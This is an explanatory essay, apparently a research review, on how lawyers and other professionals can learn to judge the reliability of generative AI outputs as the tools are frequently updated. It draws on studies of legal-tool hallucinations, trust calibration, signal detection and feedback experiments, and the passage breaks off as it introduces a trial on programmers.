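# Can professionals learn to judge AI outputs when the tools keep changing?

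## What professionals must judge, and how fast it changes

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code or images in response to written requests. Lawyers use them to research case law, programmers to write software, doctors to summarise patient records and journalists to work through long documents. These professionals must decide whether to act on what the tool produces, and they are usually responsible for the result. Professionals tend to develop this kind of judgement over years of using the same instruments, but AI companies change or replace their products within weeks or months. It is therefore unclear whether people can learn to judge the outputs well, and how much hands-on practice and formal testing each contribute.

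In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a lawyer in Ohio has a client who employs someone whose disability makes it difficult to get to work. She asks her firm's AI research tool whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Ohio, to accommodate that difficulty. A minute later she has a two-page memo with half a dozen citations. Her firm relied on a published study to choose the tool and set rules for checking it. That study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), tested three commercial legal research tools on this question and about 200 others, and found that 17% to 33% of answers were false or falsely sourced, depending on the tool.

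One of the three, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, appeared to run on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Suppose the lawyer uses this product, and the vendor has since given it a newer model and a different search system but kept the name. The percentage her firm relied on would then describe a tool she no longer has. Even with an up-to-date percentage, she would not know whether the memo on her screen is right.

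### How the tools produce an answer

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software around it selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well. They then adjust the numbers further so that the model gives the kind of replies people find useful. The model doesn't look up facts in this process unless someone has added a step to do so.

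Magesh and colleagues use the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. Countless documents date it to 1954, so a model asked for the year puts nearly all the probability on 1954. The training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure district court case, but the model will still generate a realistic-looking year. In a made-up example, it might put 60% on 1994, 25% on 1993 and the rest on other years. The software commonly draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, so if ten colleagues asked the same question, about six would read 1994 and two or three would read 1993. The differences grow in a long answer because the model computes each word partly from the words it has already generated.

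Developers can often make a model's answers vary less with a setting called temperature, though some vendors discourage using it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers building on Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Someone using a finished legal or medical product may never see the setting.

When a model gives a year, the sentence reads equally well whether the year is right or wrong. Grammar, professional tone and citation format recur in millions of documents, and a model almost always reproduces them correctly. A specific fact, such as the year, may have appeared in the training data only once or not at all. Readers are used to treating clumsy or hesitant prose in a colleague's memo as a possible sign of weak research, and sometimes it is. That cue is of little use with a model's output, because the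 same process generates the true sentences and the false ones.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. One test question contained the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

Legal research products try to reduce such errors through retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a database for relevant documents, then gives the model their text along with the question. Magesh and colleagues compare the difference this makes to the difference between closed-book and open-book settings. If a user asks for the year of an obscure case, the system can find the court record and include the date in the model's input, so the model need not rely on its training for the answer.

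Both steps can fail. Search systems mostly rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question, so a highly ranked passage may come from the wrong state or from before the law changed. Some legal questions have no single document that settles them. In the writing step, the model may follow a general rule that was common in its training text instead of the exception the search found. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, presumably because of the shared name. A different judge, Leonie Brinkema, wrote that opinion, which was unpublished and cited by only one later decision outside the case's own history.

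Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or falsely claims that a source supports a statement. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents.

### Two kinds of judgement

The lawyer in Ohio needs to estimate how often her tool errs on a given kind of task, which is tool-level judgement. She might reckon that it wrongly answers one in five questions about regional differences in the law, but far fewer about settled doctrine. This helps her decide which work to give the tool and how much time to set aside for checking.

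She also needs item-level judgement, which means deciding whether a particular output is right. Another Lexis+ AI answer presented the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs* in 2022. The answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which is real and which no court has overturned, but which describes the old *Casey* rule. A lawyer who only checks that the link opens and that *Reynolds* still stands will accept the answer, but one who knows *Dobbs* can reject it immediately, whatever tool produced it.

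Neither judgement can replace the other. If one answer in five is wrong, a lawyer with ten answers should expect about two bad ones, but she cannot tell from the rate which ones. A low error rate can also make her too confident. Suppose a memo makes 20 statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole memo is free of error is then 0.98^20, or about two in three.

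The two kinds of judgement may also become outdated at different rates. An estimate of a tool's error rate applies to one version of the tool, and a change of model can make it worthless. The knowledge that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* remains useful until the law changes. But item-level judgement also includes habits about where to look for errors, and these can become outdated. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and the obvious lesson was to check that cited cases exist. An answer from a retrieval tool will often pass that check and still be wrong, because the case is real but the answer misstates what it decided. Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. To find one, the user has to read the source, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim.

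### How fast the tools change

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single Capabilities Index. In July 2026, it reviewed how long each leading model had held first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026, and the median leader after GPT-4 lasted about seven weeks. Based on the release dates and scores in a later Epoch AI table, six newer models had taken first place by 14 March 2025, when a journal accepted the study of legal tools.

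The count is somewhat generous because it treats any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even a rise within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that several leads would last moderately longer under a stricter rule. The scores also change as new tests come in. GPT-5.5 Pro led in the July analysis, but the later table puts Claude Fable 5 slightly ahead, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely.

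Newer figures show no slowdown. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 12 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between 7 October and 18 November 2026, out of 44 in the year to that point. That is about two a week, up from fewer than one a week earlier in the year. The list includes both flagship models and small, cheap ones, so few professionals will have come across them all. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a separate index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The two models had come out a day apart.

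A professional's tool may change more slowly or more often than the leading model does. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so a vendor that builds on it could keep a product on one version for a year. But updates can also change a tool's settings, sources or surrounding software without changing the model.

ChatGPT users can find it hard to know which version of a model they are using. *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 Sol to the chat page in a version tuned for everyday conversation. The model had reached Work and Codex, the parts of the product for office tasks and programming, about a week earlier, and OpenAI said the chat update did not change the models there. The article adds that users on the free plan did not get the new model and that access for Enterprise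 staff depended on their administrators. Artificial Analysis had independently scored the version of GPT-6.2 Sol for software developers, so an employee who looked up that score and then opened the chat page would be using a different version.

The same update set an end date for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it on 9 July 2026 and is due to remove it from ChatGPT on 23 December, after 167 days, so anyone who learned how it behaves will have had less than half a year to use that knowledge. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the old model call the replacement inferior. This is an impression, and the OpenAI test results relayed by unwire.hk do not settle it, because they compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 and leave out GPT-5.6.

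Many people are in this position, at least in law. LexisNexis surveyed 543 legal professionals in 2026, and 94% of them used AI in their legal work, 69% for legal research, according to Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers increasingly prefer AI grounded in legal sources*. LexisNexis sells AI research tools, and the lawyers who answer its surveys may be more enthusiastic users than lawyers in general. An earlier survey of 1,200 lawyers in the United Kingdom, cited by Magesh and colleagues, found that only 14% used generative AI at least weekly. The two figures measure different things in different samples, so comparing them doesn't show how much use has grown. In the LexisNexis survey, 83% worried about inaccurate or fabricated information and 52% about relying on AI too much, so lawyers seem more ready to doubt the tool than their own use of it.

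### What would have to be learnable

For tool-level judgement, someone must be able to estimate the current version's error rate on the work at hand while that version is still in use. The estimate must be accurate enough to decide how much checking the work needs. The lawyer need not make it herself, since a firm or professional body could measure the rate once and share it.

One person working alone has little time to learn how often a model is wrong before another overtakes it. The median stay of a leading model at the top of Epoch AI's index is seven weeks. A lawyer who thoroughly checks one answer every working day would check 35 in that time. If seven of the 35 are wrong, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 10% to 36%. That range includes the error rates of both the best and the worst legal tools in the 2025 study.

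Item-level judgement is harder to delegate, because whoever signs the memo has to recognise the wrong paragraph in it. Trainees and partners would both have to be able to learn this skill, and it would have to work on the current version's errors, which may differ from the ones they learned from. How long they have to learn it is less clear than it is for error rates, because knowledge of the law outlasts any model, while a feel for one tool's typical mistakes may not.

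The question is whether professionals and their organisations can learn how often the current version of a tool errs on their kind of task, and which of its outputs are wrong, before the next update changes both.

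## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) brought together engineers' and psychologists' research on trust in machines, and researchers on generative AI still build on it. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly people's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

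### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Points above the line are overtrust and points below it are distrust. For a tool that answers questions, capability can be measured as the share of answers that are right, and trust as the share the user expects to be right. A lawyer who expects 80% of a tool's answers to be right is on the line if 80% of them are.

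She may still be poorly equipped to use the tool. Suppose it gets 95% right on settled doctrine and 65% right on regional differences in the law, and she asks equally many questions of each kind. Her estimate of 80% is correct on average but wrong for both kinds of question. She lacks resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If she expected 82% on doctrine and 78% on regional questions, she would have the order right, but she would expect a gap of 4 points when the actual gap is 30.

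Specificity is how closely trust tracks differences between parts of a tool and changes in the tool over time. A lawyer whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the tool's search to find relevant cases but not trust the model to state what they decided. Trust with high temporal specificity follows changes in capability as they happen, while trust with low temporal specificity reflects only the tool's long-run capability. Updates make high temporal specificity especially hard to achieve, since nothing may prompt the user to reconsider.

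These terms all describe trust in a tool, or in part of a tool at a particular time, so they mostly concern judging the tool rather than judging whether a particular paragraph is wrong.

### From trust to reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and people often have one without the other. Lee and See point out that operators who trust a machine may still not use it, either because they have no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on something they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of someone who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

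A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

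Behaviour is also hard to measure. The simplest measures are how often a person ends up agreeing with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, but neither takes account of whether the AI was right. It is better to count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice), but even these counts can mislead. If a doctor and an AI independently reach the same correct diagnosis, the doctor's agreement looks like good reliance even though the advice may have made no difference.

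Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people to decide both before and after they see the advice. They then keep only the cases in which the first decision and the advice disagreed and one of the two was right.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
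| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

This gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first decision was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first decision when it was right and the advice is wrong. A perfect judge would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues expect that nobody will in practice, because some errors have no pattern a person could recognise.

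They tried the measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them, and got no feedback on these 16. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Without the highlights, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. With them, the figures were 39% and 69%. Only the rise in AI reliance was statistically significant, and only barely.

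Participants who saw no highlighted words switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time, so they were almost equally reluctant to take either. This makes it doubtful that holding firm against wrong advice 72% of the time shows they could recognise it to a high degree, as Schemmer and colleagues suggest. The highlighted words widened the difference to about 8 points (39% for right advice against 31% for wrong), which is better evidence that people could tell the two apart, although final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

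Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to correct AI advice is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, whether or not doing so is wise.

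A bigger limitation for professionals is that, as Raees and Papangelis report, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and 20 used the design with two decisions. A lawyer who asks for a memo usually has no first answer of her own to compare it with, which is often why she asked. A measure for her situation has to work from a simpler record of which outputs she accepted, which she rejected, and which turned out to be wrong.

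### Telling discernment from scepticism

Suppose three lawyers each read the same 100 answers from a research tool. Twenty of the answers are wrong, and an independent check has identified which. Each lawyer accepts or rejects every answer without looking anything up.

| Reader | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 80 | 0.86 |
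| B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 70 | 0.85 |
| C | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 88 | 2.12 |

B catches more than twice as many errors as A, but also rejects more than four times as many good answers. A makes more correct judgements overall, but that does not settle which of them judges better, because someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also score 80.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates a reader's scepticism from their discernment. It assumes that every answer strikes the reader as more or less suspicious. Right answers cluster around a low level of suspicion and wrong answers around a higher one, but the two clusters overlap. Discernment is the distance between the clusters. The reader rejects every answer above some threshold of suspicion, and a more sceptical reader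 sets a lower threshold.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") expresses that distance in standard deviations. To calculate it, take the share of wrong answers the reader rejected, H, and the share of right answers the reader rejected, F. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 25% becomes −0.67 and 6.25% becomes −1.53. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

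For A, d′ is −0.67 − (−1.53), or 0.86. For B it is 0.25 − (−0.60), or 0.85. A and B can tell right from wrong about equally well, and differ only in how suspicious an answer has to seem before they reject it. A's threshold is 1.53 standard deviations above the average right answer, and B's is 0.60 above it. If A lowered the threshold to B's level, A's results would almost match B's. C's threshold lies between the two, at 1.28, but C's clusters are much further apart, with a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12.

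A warning to be careful might make A judge like B without teaching A anything about the errors. B accepts 7 fewer wrong answers than A but rejects 17 more right ones, so B's threshold is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. To judge like C, however, either reader would have to learn something about what wrong answers look like.

The calculation assumes that both clusters are bell-shaped and have the same spread. It also needs a fair number of wrong answers. If A had happened to catch 7 errors instead of 5, A's d′ would have been 1.15, so a small difference between two colleagues on a test of this size doesn't show much.

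Some older evidence also suggests that willingness to trust is different from gullibility. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 19%. The result surprised researchers, and it's hard to explain if trusting people accept more output whether or not it is correct.

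An intervention can also improve a score for appropriate reliance without improving discernment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. When most advice is correct, anything that makes people accept more of it tends to raise such a score. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations in earlier studies often failed to improve appropriate reliance and sometimes made it worse.

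### What readers can tell from the text alone

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

The researchers gave multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to GPT-4o. For the multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then showed people the question and the model's written explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was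 to be correct. Across the two main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers.

The calibration gap, one of two gaps that Steyvers and colleagues studied, is the difference between how closely a model's confidence matches the actual share of correct answers and how closely readers' confidence does. Readers did much worse than the models, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

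The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had received higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, while readers who saw the standard explanations scored 59% to 60%. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, these readers had a d′ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, less than half that of readers A and B in the made-up example.

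Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so readers seem to have treated length as a sign of quality. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" from an unsure model and "I am sure" from a confident one. This was a simulation based on ratings they had already collected, since they had assigned the wording to answers without regard to the model's confidence.

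Even then, people did not answer the multiple-choice questions any better. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know which one to choose instead. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. In the cases where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

These results probably underestimate what a professional could do. The participants were lay people, and most lacked the specialist knowledge the academic questions required. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were no better at judging the answers, but a self-rating is not a test of knowledge. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and newer models have since replaced all three. A more limited finding should still carry over, which is that readers who know little about a subject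 can't tell much from how an answer reads about whether it is true.

### When a check is worth its cost

A professional can check an answer against another source instead of judging it from the text alone. Checking takes time, so she needs to know when it is worthwhile. That depends on the chance that the answer is wrong (p), the chance that a check would catch the error (d, unrelated to d′), the loss if she acts on a wrong answer (L), and the time the check takes (c).

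If she doesn't check, her expected loss is p × L. If she does, she pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when the second amount is below the first, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors and costs $50 of the lawyer's time, and a wrong answer would cost $10,000. If the tool errs 5% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 on average, which is more than it costs. If the tool errs 0.5% of the time, a check saves $40 on average, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 0.625%.

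An outdated estimate of the error rate can therefore lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the lawyer measured 0.5% in the spring and stopped checking, and an update then raised the rate to 5%. She now loses an average of $350 on every unchecked answer, because a $50 check would save her $400. If she instead still believes the rate is 5% after an update has lowered it to 0.5%, she wastes only $10 per answer. She is also less likely to discover the more expensive mistake, because without checking she no longer learns which answers are wrong. A few checks on answers that seem safe can be worth more than the formula suggests, since they keep the estimate of p up to date.

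However, a change in the error rate doesn't always affect whether an answer is worth checking. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested erred 17% to 33% of the time. If a wrong answer would cost $10,000 and the lawyer uses the same kind of check, she should check the answers at either end of that range. The difference between the two rates would affect her decision only if a wrong answer cost between about $190 and $370.

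The rule also shows what discernment is worth. Suppose that a wrong answer among the 100 costs $600, and that readers check the answers they reject instead of discarding them. Checking is then worth the cost whenever the chance of error is above about 10%. Before anyone reads the answers, that chance is 20%, so all of them need checking. Once Reader C has read them, the 76 that C accepts can go unchecked, because only 4 of those, or about 5%, are wrong. The error rate is 17% among the answers that A accepts and 12% among those that B accepts, so with their present thresholds, both still need to check every answer.

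The formula assumes that correcting an error takes no effort once someone has found it, and that checking never leads someone to reject a right answer. It also ignores the possibility that d may fall when errors are rare. Still, people seem to make a rough version of the same calculation. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer mattered more to them, for example when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss rather than mislabelling the mood of a tweet.

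### How users adjust after finding errors

Most people use language models without any such calculation. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations had affected their trust. They define a hallucination as an output that appears plausible but is factually incorrect. They ran the survey online between December 2024 and January 2025, using mostly open questions about ChatGPT.

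Of the users surveyed, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who lost trust had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, so the figures partly reflect the effect of the survey itself. Most respondents kept using the tools but became more selective about when to believe them, which Ryser and colleagues describe as trust calibration.

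The survey shows that people adjust their trust, but it can't show whether they adjust it by the right amount, because nobody measured how often the tool was wrong on the respondents' tasks. Some answers suggest that people confuse reliability with stakes. One person claimed to trust the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. The chance that an answer is wrong doesn't depend on what the user plans to do with it, so in the rule for checking, the stakes should change L but not p. This person may well check at the right times, but someone who raises p only for important questions will overestimate the tool on all the others.

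Another respondent checked answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". That works for someone like reader C. For someone who knows as little about the subject as the participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, it is little better than choosing at random which answers to check. Ryser and colleagues nevertheless recommend intuition as a guide where verification isn't feasible, though they acknowledge that it can create false confidence. They leave the effect of software updates on trust to future research.

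### If everything must be checked anyway

One could object that calibration is the wrong goal for professionals. A lawyer is responsible for every citation she files, so she has to check all of them whether the tool errs 5% or 0.5% of the time. Lee and See give this some support when they write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". Someone who can inspect every output needs trust less. A rule to check everything also doesn't go out of date when the tool is updated.

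The objection is right about checks that are quick and conclusive. Opening every cited case to see that it exists takes little time, and a lawyer should do it however much she trusts the tool. But that check misses answers that cite a real case but misstate it. To catch those, she has to read the decisions, which could take hours for a memo the tool wrote in a minute.

People check only part of the AI output they use, even when they believe they check it all. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified outputs, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Yet some who said they verified everything also admitted accepting the model's summaries uncritically. Fully checking a summary requires reading the original document, which takes away most of the time saved.

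A rule that requires a check on every output also leaves open how thorough the check should be, which again depends on the error rate. With the same figures as before ($10,000 at stake, $50 a check, 80% of errors caught), a first check on a tool that errs 5% of the time leaves 1% of answers wrong. If a second person working independently would catch 80% of those, the second check saves $80 on average, more than its $50 cost. For a tool that errs 2% of the time, the second check would save only $32. The lawyer who must check everything therefore still needs to know how often her tool errs to decide whether one check is enough.

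## Whether experience with a tool teaches its reliability

Using her research tool for a few months is the most obvious way for the lawyer in Ohio to learn how often it errs. People get to know cars, colleagues and spreadsheets this way, but whether it works for a research tool depends largely on what she later finds out about its answers.

The psychologist Gary Klein had worked with fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions quickly and often couldn't say how. Daniel Kahneman had studied experts whose confident judgements were less accurate than simple formulas. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Kahneman concluded that both kinds of expert exist, and that whether practice leads to sound judgement depends mainly on the conditions in which people learn.

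People learn good judgement from experience only if the situation contains regular cues. A fire commander can often predict what a fire will do from its smoke, heat and sound, because the same signs tend to come before the same events. Share prices offer few such cues, so decades of picking shares teach very little. People also need quick, clear and repeated feedback on their judgements. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, so someone who has learned the wrong lesson can feel just as confident as someone who has learned the right one.

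Robin Hogarth drew a similar distinction in *Educating Intuition* (2001). He calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback correctly links people's judgements to what happened, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. He retells the story of a doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients' tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Because each new case seemed to confirm his skill, more experience could only make him more confident in it.

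Applied to generative AI, the argument is that people need regular cues and prompt, accurate feedback to judge a tool well, and that in much of their work with these tools they don't get the feedback. Using a tool every day would then not be enough to make anyone good at judging it. The argument fails if people can learn a tool's reliability without feedback, or if most professionals get enough feedback after all. (Updates to the tool also make the cues less regular, which is a separate problem.)

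### Learning with and without the right answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested the need for feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation.

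In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in this conversation measures how much they had come to rely on it. Only some groups saw the correct answer after every conversation. The table gives the results for conversations with an AI adviser.

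| Experiment | Last question | Correct answers shown | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant was sure about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
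| 4 | One the participant was sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. The best evidence comes from Experiment 3, which randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. In that experiment, the always-wrong adviser even seems to have been more persuasive without feedback (48% against 38%), but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

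With feedback, four conversations were enough to produce a large difference in how people judged the adviser, but not in how well they judged what it told them. In experiment 3, the participants had answered the last question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, before the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Someone who judged each answer perfectly would have kept the right one whichever adviser they had. But among people whose adviser had been reliable until then, 67% of those who got feedback followed it into its first mistake, compared with 38% of those who got none.

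It was reasonable for participants to defer to the adviser, because they had just learned that it was right on all four questions while they were wrong on two, despite having felt fairly sure about all four. But their deference means that feedback on a tool's record can improve people's judgement of its overall reliability and still leave them vulnerable to being misled when a good tool errs. In experiment 1, where people were unsure of their last answer, the adviser persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood and 76% when it argued for the truth, a difference that could be due to chance.

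People relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and trust it more as it proved reliable. In experiment 4, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI adviser in the first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those whose adviser was another participant. Feedback mattered mainly because it gave people a reason to rely less on a bad adviser. A professional who gets no feedback may keep the trust she started with.

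In the early conversations of experiment 3, people without feedback gave way to 81% of the true answers that the adviser pressed on them but only 48% of the false ones. Yet by the last conversation, those who had heard only false arguments were no more sceptical of the adviser than those who had heard only true ones, so doubting individual answers had not led them to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

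The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university. Experiment 4 recruited adults online, but all of them got feedback. Nobody earned more for being right, and all five conversations were in a single session, whereas a lawyer may use a tool hundreds of times a year. The researchers also told the model which answer to argue for, so it argued skilfully even when the answer was wrong. A research tool that misreads a case hasn't been told to defend the error, so the mistake may be easier to spot.

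In another respect, the experiments made learning easier than it is at work, because an adviser that is always wrong should be easy to recognize as unreliable. If a tool errs 20% of the time, someone who gets feedback on four answers has a 41% chance of seeing no errors (0.8^4).

### When people see the errors and barely react

People may not use feedback well even when they get it immediately. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults close to ideal conditions for learning how reliable a simulated AI assistant was. Each participant worked through 30 questions, ten each on grammar, travel plans and pictures. The assistant got 30% of the grammar questions right, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the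 AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer next to the correct one. They then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Their version treats a person's starting belief as a number of imaginary answers already seen. For example, someone might expect the AI to be right 70% of the time, and believe this as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, seven of them right. After one wrong answer the count is seven out of eleven, so their estimate should fall to 64%. To measure how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers asked them in advance how a right or a wrong answer would change their estimate. On average, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule implies. In the example, the estimate would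 fall only to 67%.

This average combines two different responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that people left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it about as far as Bayes' rule implies. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, because people may round their answers, not report small changes or get tired of moving a slider.

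Even so, the estimates were still poor after ten answers. Participants who changed an estimate at least once were off by an average of 21 percentage points, and those who never changed one were off by about 30. A written tally would have given them the exact figure. Less surprising results didn't explain why some people never changed their estimates, and people who kept repeating an estimate didn't clearly differ from the others in how much they knew about AI.

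Biswas and colleagues also point out that someone might change their belief about a tool but still rely on it as much as before. Their reanalysis doesn't show this, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues do. In experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them still took its advice in the last conversation. They were unsure of their own answer to that question, so they had little besides the advice to base a decision on. A professional who asks a tool about something she doesn't know is in a similar position.

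### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that programmers had not learned how useful their AI tools were. If use alone taught this, programmers should be among the first to learn it, because they can run the code and so get quicker feedback on AI output than most professionals.

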